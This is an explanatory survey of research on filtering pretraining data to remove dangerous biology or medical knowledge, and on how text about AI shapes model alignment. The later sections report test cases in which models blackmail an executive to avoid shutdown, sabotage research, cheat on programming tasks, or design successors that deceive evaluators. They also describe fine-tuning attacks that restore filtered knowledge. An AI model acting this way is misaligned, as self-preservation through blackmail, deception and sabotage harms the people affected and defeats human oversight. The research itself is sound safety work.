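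## Removing a subject from the training text

Some knowledge can help people cause harm, and a model that has learned it may pass it on to anyone who asks. Developers mostly deal with this after pretraining, by teaching the model to refuse certain questions. But the knowledge stays in the weights. A clever prompt can sometimes bring it out, and anyone who can download the weights can fine-tune the refusals away. Removing a dangerous subject from the training text might avoid this problem. It also provides a simple test of whether controlling the text controls what a model learns, because developers can delete a subject and check whether the model learned it anyway.

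### A keyword list and a classifier

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models after removing text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. They measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge by asking about harmless facts closely related to it. WMDP-Bio also comes with 24,453 scientific papers on the same topics.

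The filter begins with a list of 6,178 technical terms. The team had a language model extract terms from about 15,000 of the papers, and kept a term only if at least 40 per cent of its occurrences came from papers on the target subject rather than from general biology. A text search flags every document that contains two or more of the terms and lets the rest through, which clears more than 91 per cent of the corpus with very little computation. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then scores the flagged documents and restores those that fall below a threshold. The classifier is needed because the list includes terms such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", which often appear in harmless text.

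Building and running both stages took 0.83 per cent as much computation as training the model. About half of that went into synthetic examples for the classifier, such as scientific papers rewritten as lectures or exams.

The team's "strong filter" skips the classifier and deletes every document the keyword list flags, which came to 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents. With the classifier added at a threshold of 0.5, the two stages together removed only 0.94 per cent. If the classifier was roughly right, eight in nine of the documents the strong filter deleted were about something else. The team accepted this because it wanted high recall. The keyword list caught 98 per cent of the target documents in a labelled test set, with a precision of 44 per cent, but the subject was far more common in that set than on the web.

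O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, the last 50 billion in midtraining. The web text came from a deduplicated version of the DCLM corpus, which had already passed strict quality filters. They repeated some of the text in the filtered corpora so that every model was trained on the same number of tokens.

The test also had to be fixed. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on WMDP-Bio, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, and three other models all answered 405 of the questions correctly when shown only the options. The team discarded those questions and kept the other 868. It also made a harder version that never shows the model the four options together and instead compares the probabilities the model gives to each answer separately.

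| Filter in pretraining | Filter in midtraining | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Keyword list | Keyword list | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Keyword list | Both stages | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.25% | 25.74% | 57.37% |

General ability, measured as an average over four tests of knowledge, common sense and reading, hardly changed. With one model per filter, a difference of a point or two means little. On the harder version of WMDP-Bio, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On multiple choice, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's margin over chance, though some of that margin may be skill at guessing among options. Extra training on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents raised the scores of both the filtered and the unfiltered model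 by about two points, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the low scores.

These models are weak by commercial standards. The unfiltered one scored 53 per cent on the full question set, compared with 72 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size that Meta trained for much longer.

### Teaching the subject back

Anyone who downloads a filtered model can try to teach it the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues tried this by fine-tuning their models on the WMDP papers for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, which took 17 hours on two processors. The filtered models resisted throughout. The team estimates that they were more than ten times as resistant as the best post-training safeguards it compared, which scramble a finished model's activations on the target subject. Even fine-tuning on text unrelated to biology quickly broke those safeguards, but it left the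 filtered models' scores unchanged.

Still, 300 million tokens is only about 0.06 per cent of each model's training data. O'Brien and colleagues concede that the amount is small in absolute terms, and that anyone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning could easily run thousands more. They put more weight on the difficulty of finding the right text. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. That difficulty would stop an amateur more reliably than it would stop a government.

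O'Brien and colleagues also expected false information to strengthen the effect. They had a Claude model rewrite the papers to fill them with errors, then mixed the results into the midtraining data. The models relearned the subject slightly more slowly by one measure, but their scores on other tests often went up. They suspect that even false text about biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

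Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success by changing the learning rule. While training on a filtered corpus, they interleaved sign-reversed updates that made medical text harder for the model to predict. With a model of 1 billion weights, an attacker trying to match an unfiltered model's loss then needed over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

### Anthropic's weapons filter

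Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar experiment at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and trained pairs of models from scratch with and without it. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Chen and colleagues call this a reduction of 33 per cent, because they count only the margin over guessing:

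$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25}=\frac{2.9}{8.7}\approx 0.33.$$

They found no significant loss in general knowledge, code or prose. By the same calculation, O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed about 42 per cent of the margin on multiple-choice questions. The comparison is rough because the models, thresholds and exact questions differed.

Chen and colleagues compared six kinds of classifier before choosing one. They had no labelled documents, so they used a language model to generate harmful and harmless ones. They scored all but one of the classifiers by F1, a kind of average of precision and recall that equals 1 for a perfect classifier. The exception was a simple search for listed names, which they had designed to catch only some of the harmful text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written rules, scored highest, at 0.96, but was too expensive to run over a whole corpus, so they used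 a much smaller fine-tuned model that scored 0.94.

Chen and colleagues also tried the two together, with Sonnet as an additional check. This slightly raised the trained model's score on weapons questions, although it should have worked well judging by the test scores. They suggest that real web documents differ from the synthetic ones, and that harm is hard to define in a prompt. A classifier's scores on labelled examples are evidently a poor guide to what a model will learn from the text the classifier lets through, and a developer can find that out only by training the model.

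### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter keeps or deletes a whole page, even if only one sentence on it is about the subject. Rathi and Radford (2026) argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that models can learn from such sentences. Their example is GPT-2 (2019), which learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. A document filter strict enough to catch every such phrase would also delete a lot of English text.

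Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They chose to remove medicine and keep biology, a neighbouring subject, because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too weak to show dangerous skills.

To label tokens, they began with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. They used Claude models to describe the features and found 600 medical ones. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". Labelling a whole corpus this way would take too much computation, so they trained a small classifier to reproduce the labels. It uses the words on both sides of a token, since "virus"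 may be a medical or a computing term.

Rathi and Radford tried two ways of acting on the labels. With loss masking, the flagged tokens stay in the text but drop out of the loss. If $m_t$ is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other, the next-token loss becomes

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t\,\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

With masking, training no longer rewards the model for predicting words flagged as medical. The model still sees those words in intact sentences, so it may learn something about medicine from how ordinary text continues after them. Removal also replaces each flagged token with a placeholder, which avoids that risk but leaves holes in the text.

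Researchers compared token filtering with document filtering by training models of 521 million parameters on corpora from which they had removed between 3 and 50 per cent of the tokens. At the same loss on medical text, the token-filtered models consistently had a lower loss on biology than the document-filtered ones.

#### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford report their main result as a compute slowdown. They measure a filtered model's loss on medical text and estimate how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The slowdown is the compute used to train the filtered model divided by that estimate.

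Suppose unfiltered models reach a medical loss of 4.00 with 1 unit of computation, 3.60 with 10 units, 3.24 with 100 and 2.92 with 1,000. A filtered model trained with 1,000 units has a loss of 3.60. An unfiltered model reaches the same loss with 10 units, so the slowdown is $1{,}000/10 = 100$. For the largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, Rathi and Radford found a slowdown of over 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering.

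The ratios are so large partly because loss falls slowly as computation grows. On the invented curve above, a 7,000-fold slowdown means a loss about 50 per cent higher than that of an unfiltered model of the same size, and a 30-fold slowdown means one about 17 per cent higher. The 7,000-fold estimate also seems to require extending the trend line below the smallest model in the study. If training tokens grow in proportion to weights, computation grows with the square of the number of weights, so an unfiltered model with one seven-thousandth of the computation would have about 22 million weights, roughly a third as many as that smallest model.

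The effect was also large on other tests. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored near chance. With token filtering, their written answers to common health questions scored at least ten times lower for correctness, and included the claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Scores fell slightly in biology but not in other sciences or the humanities.

Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect on larger models, measured against unfiltered models of the same size, which is encouraging for their use on commercial models. Less encouragingly, larger filtered models needed less medical text to catch up when retrained, as a share of their original training. Rathi and Radford also compared the filters with an unlearning method, which is meant to erase a subject from a finished model. At 1.8 billion weights, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing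 the unlearning, while undoing loss masking took 3 times as many and undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many.

That last figure is hard to reconcile with the more than tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues found for a document filter. The two teams attacked different safeguards and measured success differently. Rathi and Radford asked when a model's loss on medical papers matched an unfiltered model's, while O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to questions on a narrower subject. It is therefore still uncertain how much protection a document filter gives against retraining, even for small models.

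#### Bad labels

Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on about 11 per cent of tokens. To measure the effect of such errors, they flipped some of its labels at random and trained new models. Even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective, though the effect levelled off as errors became common.

A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold, so that the filter removes nearly all the medical text along with a good deal of harmless text. A large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from what remains. Rathi and Radford found that this works, but more aggressive filters made the models worse at everything else. This loss will be most serious for a developer who is already short of text.

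Coarse labels did less harm than random errors. When Rathi and Radford gave every token the label of its whole document or sentence, the resulting token classifiers were only slightly worse. But Rathi and Radford got their labels from models far more capable than the ones they were training, and a company building the most capable model in existence has no better model to label its corpus.

### Whether a filtered model can still refuse

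Longpre, Yauney and colleagues found that filtering toxic text out of the training data can make a model worse at recognising toxic text. If the same happened with medicine, a model trained without medical text might answer medical questions with confident nonsense and be unable to learn to decline them.

Rathi and Radford tested this by fine-tuning their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and refused hardly any ordinary questions. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering failed to learn the distinction and refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

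Their explanation is that the model can learn to refuse whenever the text contains words it was never trained to predict, which requires no understanding of medicine. In a further test that supports this, the filtered models could tell medical text from other text about as well as unfiltered ones, but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse the whole removed subject, but not to refuse one part of it and discuss another.

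### What filtering fails to prevent

#### The gpt-oss result

In contrast to these successes, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025. The claim comes from an OpenAI study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025).

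For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused an earlier model's filter for weapons-related text and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model whose biology data had not been cut this way. Because the two models did about equally well on general tests, the researchers expected o4-mini to be better at biology. After they trained both models not to refuse, gpt-oss did as well in biology as would be expected from its general ability. They concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

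This is weak evidence against filtering. The comparison concerns the halved biology data and cannot isolate the effect of the weapons filter. Halving a dataset leaves half of it for the model to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list caught 98 per cent of the target documents in its test. The comparison also covers only two models, which may have differed in other ways. It does show that a developer can take a measure that sounds cautious, at the scale of a commercial model, and get no visible effect. Wallace and colleagues add a more hopeful reading, that an attacker may gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology.

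#### Information in the prompt

A model trained without a subject can still use information about it that appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the summary. The safeguards that scramble activations prevented this, and combining them with filtering gave the best protection overall. However, no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

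O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can give a model the right passage already has it, and that a person can use a search tool as well as a model can. This answer is fair for single facts, but weaker for a model that can search on its own, read hundreds of papers and combine them faster than its user could.

The weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting the model to a library of sensitive papers only for users the company has vetted. Rathi and Radford propose offering the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one. They argue that the company would not have to pay for two full training runs, because it could train the missing subject back into the filtered model fairly efficiently.

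#### Skills from harmless text

A filter finds text about a subject, but a model may get better at that subject from text about something else. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier looks for medical knowledge, and that some text may improve medical skill without containing any. Casper and colleagues ask whether dangerous abilities could emerge from documents that filters correctly kept. They cite research in which models inferred facts that no single training document contained. No theory predicts when this will happen in a commercial model.

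Rathi and Radford also suggest that filtering might eventually become less effective as models grow. A sufficiently capable model could learn a removed subject from the few documents the filter misses, or from a few examples in a prompt. In their tests, filtering became more effective with size, but their largest model had 1.8 billion weights. They argue that filtering would help even if this trend reversed. A model that had never learned the subject would have to work it out step by step, giving a monitoring program more text in which to detect the attempt. That depends on developers being able to read the model's reasoning and trust it.

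Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that removing an entire branch of science gives durable protection, but removing a niche topic within one does not. They leave open what would happen with computer security, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

### The same tools in a censor's hands

A government could use a filter to remove a massacre from a model's knowledge of history. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers who make AI systems safer are also unintentionally giving censors better tools, because the methods work equally well no matter who decides what counts as harmful.

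Much of Ball and Hackemann's evidence comes from China, where rules in force since 2023 require generated text to reflect "socialist core values". They cite a 2024 *Financial Times* report that Chinese AI companies begin by filtering out problematic information and building a database of sensitive keywords. They also describe an official training corpus of "mainstream values" prepared by the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper.

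They regard expense as the main limit on this use of filtering. A censor needs access to the whole training process and enough computation to train a model from scratch, whereas adding a hidden instruction to a finished chatbot costs almost nothing. But filtering changes the model more deeply, because a model cannot produce what it never learned unless someone supplies the information later.

The technical results strengthen the objection in one respect. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list worked because their subject has a distinctive vocabulary, and most political events also have one, made up of names, dates and places. A reader who gets a refusal at least learns that something is being withheld, whereas a filtered model may give a vague or false answer. The omission would also be hard for others to repair by fine-tuning. However, a reader can get around the filter by pasting in an honest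 account, which the model will then use.

Ball and Hackemann accept that alignment research prevents serious harm and do not want it to stop. They call for a choice of competing models, better audits, public education and more reflection by researchers about misuse. Audits would need information that developers have not disclosed. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading companies mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the effect.

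### Knowledge and dispositions

Removing text about dangerous biology made models worse at the subject, and the loss was hard to reverse. Removing toxic text has had less consistent effects, and Li, Chen and colleagues found that adding some toxic text made a model easier to correct. O'Brien and colleagues propose that the results differ because the first filter targets knowledge and the second targets a disposition. Knowledge consists of precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, so a model trained without those documents has little else to learn the facts from. A disposition, such as rudeness or a readiness to go along with harmful requests, requires no precise information, and a model can put together an insult from words and attitudes that occur all over the web.

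To test the idea, they took two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another team, one trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful material, and tried to make both comply with harmful requests. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the other, and it was considerably more likely to comply when the prompt included several examples of compliance.

Rathi and Radford's account of refusals fits this. A model trained without medical text can detect that medical words are unfamiliar, but removing toxic text still leaves nearly all the words of a toxic sentence in the training data, in other settings. O'Brien and colleagues offer their distinction as a hypothesis, and the evidence for it comes from small models and filters of differing quality. Part of the explanation may be that dispositions appear in too many documents for any filter to catch them all.

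Some plans to make models safer involve removing text about AI from the training data. Chen and colleagues suggest deleting research papers that describe effective ways for an AI to deceive or sabotage, and documents that encourage an AI to do so. They hope this would make a model both less able and less inclined to misbehave. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, a filter is more likely to reduce the ability than the inclination.

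## What the web says about AI, and how models then behave

The training data of any recent language model includes film plots about murderous computers, news reports about chatbots, and technical papers on how an AI might deceive its makers. Developers train the model to predict this text and then tell it that it is an AI. If the AIs in that text mostly lie or resist shutdown, the model may do the same, because text about an AI usually continues that way. Researchers call this hypothesis self-fulfilling misalignment.

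Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, describe their work as the first controlled study of the idea. They define a model's alignment prior as the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model draws on when it is asked to act as a particular character. As a simplification, suppose that a prompt $s$ brings out one of several characters $c$. The chance of misaligned behaviour is then

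$$P(\text{misaligned}\mid s)=\sum_c P(c\mid s)\,P(\text{misaligned}\mid c,s).$$

Suppose a model told "You are an AI" acts as a loyal assistant 70 per cent of the time and as a film villain 30 per cent of the time. If the assistant misbehaves in 5 per cent of cases and the villain in 90 per cent, the model misbehaves in $0.7\times0.05+0.3\times0.9$, or 30.5 per cent, of cases overall. Adding text about well-behaved AIs to the training data could lower this figure by making the loyal assistant more likely. Post-training can do the same, but perhaps only for prompts like the ones it contains, so the model might still act as the villain when given an unusual prompt.

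### Four models and a two-choice test

Tice and colleagues compared four models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining text. They left the first model's corpus unfiltered and removed most text about AI from the second's. They left the other two corpora unfiltered but added synthetic documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the tokens. These documents showed AIs behaving badly in one corpus and well in the other.

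The filter used a list of terms. It deleted any document that mentioned an AI company, a fictional rogue computer such as HAL 9000, or a technical term such as "large language model". It also deleted documents that contained both a word like "robot" and a word like "dangerous". The team wanted it to catch all 230 documents about hostile AIs and other non-human minds in a hand-labelled set, so they accepted many false alarms. It flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining documents and 7.9 per cent of the midtraining ones. One of the midtraining documents was a podcast transcript containing an advertisement for a free networking course, after which the guest predicts that humans would fight any equally intelligent species.

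The team used language models to write roughly 15 million synthetic documents, including papers, news articles, lecture transcripts and film summaries. Each document describes an AI in a situation like one in the test questions. In the aligned documents, the AI often considers misbehaving but decides against it.

The test has 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote based on essays, podcasts and a textbook on AI safety. Each describes a situation and offers two actions. In one, an AI has to design its successor. It can give the successor the goals its developers specified, or make the successor loyal to the AI's own values but appear to evaluators to follow the specification. The misaligned action always brings an advantage that would help with almost any goal, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown.

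The team wrote synthetic documents for the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, and none for the 1,503 based on the textbook. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices for each set of questions. The post-trained models received the instruction "You are a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant."

| Text about AI in the corpus | Base model, matched questions | Base model, held-out questions | Post-trained, matched questions | Post-trained, held-out questions |
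|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| Filtered out | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Misaligned documents added throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| Misaligned documents added at the end | 73.5 | 67.9 | 42.6 | 38.1 |
| Aligned documents added throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Aligned documents added at the end | 0.9 | 0.6 | 9.4 | 8.7 |

Among the base models, the aligned documents had a large effect, which carried over to held-out questions, for which the team had written no documents. The harm from misaligned documents is less clear in the main comparison. Adding them throughout training raised the figure only from the unfiltered model's 45 per cent to 51 per cent, and made no difference on the held-out questions. The 45 per cent may partly reflect a weak model's confusion, since it is close to the 50 per cent that guessing would give. Always picking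 the first option would also give 50 per cent, because the team asked every question in both orders, and the unfiltered model favoured one answer position more than the other models did.

Two other models provide better evidence of harm. The team made them by training the unfiltered model on another billion tokens, half of them synthetic. The model given misaligned documents made the misaligned choice 74 per cent of the time, too often to be the result of guessing.

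The filtered model's improvement is also hard to interpret. On a separate personality test, it scored worse than the unfiltered model on traits such as psychopathy. Tice and colleagues suggest that it had learned little about how an AI system should behave and so answered closer to random.

### The result after post-training

A base model's answers matter less than those of the finished assistant. Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same post-training, first on about 2.15 million example conversations and then on about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The differences between the models shrank, but the model trained on aligned documents still made misaligned choices only 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the unfiltered model.

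The model trained on misaligned documents throughout also did better than the unfiltered one, at 21 per cent, and on the held-out questions its rate was less than half the unfiltered model's. Tice and colleagues mention a finding by Li, Chen and colleagues that toxic text in pretraining can make later correction easier, which may be the reason. But misaligned documents added only at the end left the post-trained model worse than the unfiltered one, at 43 per cent. The same kind of text therefore helped or harmed depending on its timing and amount. Someone predicting the finished model's behaviour from the contents of its corpus would probably have got the direction wrong.

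The model that saw bad examples throughout began making substantially fewer misaligned choices in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of misaligned documents had not changed. The researchers have no clear explanation for this.

They also tested ordinary open models of similar size. Given the same instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, OLMo 2 7B made the misaligned choice 8 per cent of the time on the matched questions and 4 per cent on the held-out ones, slightly better than the model trained with aligned documents. The comparison is uneven because OLMo 2 is much stronger on general tests, but a developer can evidently get a low rate of misaligned choices on this test without adding aligned documents. Adding them also lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

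### The blackmail tests

In 2025 Anthropic tested a model's behaviour more directly than multiple-choice questions do, by giving Claude Opus 4 control of the email system of a fictional company, Summit Bridge. From the messages, the model could learn that an executive called Kyle Johnson was about to take it offline, and infer that he was having an affair. According to The Indian Express, the model used blackmail in up to 96 per cent of scenarios that threatened its goals or existence. Fortune (2025) points out that the scenario left the model only two real options, to accept being replaced or to attempt blackmail. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often the model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

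In May 2026 Anthropic announced a cause. In a post on X that The Indian Express quotes, the company said it believed the behaviour came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, present the research behind this claim. They considered three explanations:

1. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally encouraged blackmail.
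2. The behaviour had spread from other parts of post-training, such as training for skills.
3. Safety training had not covered situations like this one, so the model fell back on tendencies from pretraining.

They favour the third explanation. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, but in the blackmail test the model acts on its own and uses tools. They think the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it with the behaviour its pretraining text would lead one to expect from an AI.

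In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 had an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a random name instead of "Claude", though the rate was still quite high with "Claude". This suggests that safety training improved the Claude character more than the model's idea of AIs in general.

The researchers also tried to change that general idea by training a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should think and behave. None of the stories was aimed at blackmail or the other test situations. After the same training on ordinary conversations, this model misbehaved significantly less than one that had not been trained on the stories. Training on a larger set of synthetic documents, including stories and texts about the constitution, cut the blackmail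 rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Anthropic had pretrained the base models for these experiments before it published the blackmail scenario, so they could not have learned about the test from the web.

#### Training on good examples

The more obvious remedy was to show the model how to behave in such situations. Kutasov and colleagues used three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They generated about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI with a strong goal refuses to pursue it unethically. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these reduced its average rate of misbehaviour on the tests only from 22 to 15 per cent.

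The examples worked much better when the AI also explained its ethical reasons. To get such answers, the researchers gave the model instructions about honesty and human oversight while it wrote them, then deleted the instructions before training. Training on these answers brought the rate down to about 3 per cent, and nearly tripling the amount of text brought it down to about 1 per cent.

A very different dataset did equally well with only 3 million tokens, a twenty-eighth as many. It consists of conversations in which a *user* faces the ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. Much of the benefit depended on having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate was 19 per cent.

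Training on near copies of the test also makes a good score weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly in this way, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training examples, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training.

### Whether stories about evil AI caused the blackmail

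Kutasov and colleagues compared remedies in controlled experiments. Models that differed only in whether they had trained on certain documents behaved differently, so the documents probably caused the difference. But the claim that stories about evil AI led Claude to blackmail is an inference, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause, and nobody removed those stories from Claude's training data and trained it again.

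Kutasov and colleagues argue that post-training did not cause the bad behavior, because further reinforcement learning made their models behave better, including one that had never trained on the synthetic documents. But they ran this experiment on tasks chosen to teach harmlessness. The result is evidence against their first explanation, that safety training had backfired, and we can infer little from it about whether training for skills such as coding caused the bad behavior.

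Even if the model fell back on pretraining, the relevant text need not have been about AI. Novels and news reports contain plenty of blackmail by people with something to lose. There is also an older argument that almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid being shut down, whatever stories it has trained on. Kutasov and colleagues print a sample of the model's reasoning that fits this argument rather well. The prompt had given the model the goal of serving American interests, and the model reasoned that it could not do so once decommissioned. It then concluded that the affair was its best leverage.

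The filtered model of Tice and colleagues comes closest to directly testing the cause. Removing text about AI reduced misaligned choices in small models on a multiple-choice test. However, the filter removed neutral and technical writing about AI along with the frightening stories, so the result does not show which mattered. The models with added misaligned documents show that text about bad AIs can make a model choose worse, but they trained on thousands of documents for each question, a far higher concentration than in any web scrape.

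### Tests by other teams

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an independent test of the documents that Tice and colleagues had published. OpenAI made three versions of a pretrained model the size of its o4-mini: one trained on 340 million tokens of aligned documents, one on the same amount of misaligned documents, and one on neither. It then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning, but left out safety training, which might have hidden the documents' effect.

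On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. In conversation tests, the models trained on aligned and misaligned documents mostly performed similarly, and both did as well as or better than the model with no extra documents. In tests where the model acts as an agent, such as programming tasks that it can pass only by cheating, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI calls the results preliminary and notes that other kinds of document might work better.

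The conversation tests included a version of the blackmail scenario. In that test, the aligned documents helped most, but the model also behaved better with the misaligned documents than with none. OpenAI suggests that either kind may make the subject of AI misconduct more prominent to the model, which then learns good behaviour more easily in later training. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared their first batch of stories with no stories, so some of the improvement they found might have come from any text that discusses how AIs ought to behave, whatever the AIs in it do.

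OpenAI's results also seem to conflict with the finding by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic that the benefits of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning. But the two teams used different documents and rewarded different things in later training. Anthropic rewarded harmless behaviour, which supported what the documents had taught. OpenAI rewarded correct answers to technical problems, which is a harder test of whether a disposition will last.

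In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) deliberately made the later training contradict the documents. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages, and trained models of up to 110 billion weights on documents about it. In one version the clerks follow a charter of fair rules, and in the other they pick the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned each model on 8,192 example decisions in which the fair crew was also the cheapest, so the examples fitted both motives.

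When following the charter later conflicted with cutting costs, the largest model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time if its documents had described the charter. If they had described cost-cutting clerks, it picked the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time. Documents can therefore determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples. But the effect was fragile. The model trained on documents about the charter had seen 190 million tokens of them, yet it followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time after the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2 per cent) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter.

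The model still answered questions about the charter's rules correctly, and its answers favored the rules over profit about as often as before. But those answers barely predicted its actions anymore. This is a good reason for caution about tests like the one Tice and colleagues used, in which a model chooses between described actions but never carries one out.

The documents were also poor at teaching rules that the fine-tuning examples did not demonstrate. With fine-tuning that fully supported the charter, the largest model followed two undemonstrated rules 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent without the documents. The rate for a model with 27 billion weights rose only from 26 to 37 per cent. The gains shrank further when the team replaced worked examples of those rules in the documents with descriptions of them. Most of these results come from a single training run in a simple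 invented world. Baines and colleagues also expect that leading companies have better methods than the public ones the team copied.

### How firmly pretraining holds

Tice and colleagues hoped that tendencies from pretraining would last because a model resists later changes to them. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes the main evidence for this, a study in which Ji and colleagues (2025) found that further fine-tuning quickly erased behaviour learned in earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour learned in pretraining was far more robust. Byrnes's view that most of a language model's inclinations come from pretraining is consistent with this.

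Ordinary fine-tuning does not always bring back a model's original tendencies. When Tice and colleagues trained their finished models on another 728 million tokens of programming and multiple-choice questions, each model kept roughly the rate of misaligned choices it had at the end of post-training. This is encouraging for post-training, but it is evidence against a general rule that models return to the tendencies they learned from their corpus.

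In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested a pretrained association more directly. Models that learn to cheat on programming tasks sometimes become broadly misaligned, apparently because they associate cheating with bad character. Jose and Stastny added documents that presented this kind of cheating as acceptable, then used reinforcement learning to teach the models to cheat. The models spoke well of cheating but still became strongly misaligned in other ways. Telling a model during reinforcement learning that cheating was acceptable prevented this. Tice and colleagues likewise found that their aligned documents did not prevent the broad effects of later training on narrowly bad examples.

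Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can steer a model predictably when they add a new association, but have unpredictable effects when used to override an old one. This would fit most of the other results. The models that Baines and colleagues trained had no prior information about an invented trading charter, so documents could easily teach it to them, and a few later examples could just as easily displace it. An association that appears all over the web, such as the one between cheating and bad character, is harder to change.

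Developers want dispositions that are both easy to add and permanent, but it may be hard to get both. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, half a billion tokens at the very end of training had a larger effect on the base model than ten times as much text spread throughout. A developer can repeat such a late stage with little compute until it gives a good result. But a disposition that is easy to add late may also be easy to remove. Post-training raised the rate of misaligned choices from 1 to 9 per cent in the model given aligned documents late. The model given them throughout stayed at about 9 per cent, so the two methods ended up with similar results.

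### Adding text and removing it

In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding text reduced misaligned choices much more than removing it. The filter deleted about a tenth of the documents and lowered the base model's rate of misaligned choices from 45 to 31 per cent. Adding aligned documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the tokens, lowered it to 9 per cent. Doing both lowered it to 4 per cent, but after post-training the rate was 7 per cent with both methods and 9 per cent with the aligned documents alone.

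O'Brien and colleagues' distinction between knowledge and dispositions helps explain this. A model can lack a fact, but it has to behave somehow when a prompt tells it that it is an AI facing shutdown. Without text about AIs, it draws on whatever else the corpus contains. Tice and colleagues point out that their filtered model had seen almost no examples of an AI making a high-stakes decision, while the aligned documents described the temptation and gave reasons for rejecting it.

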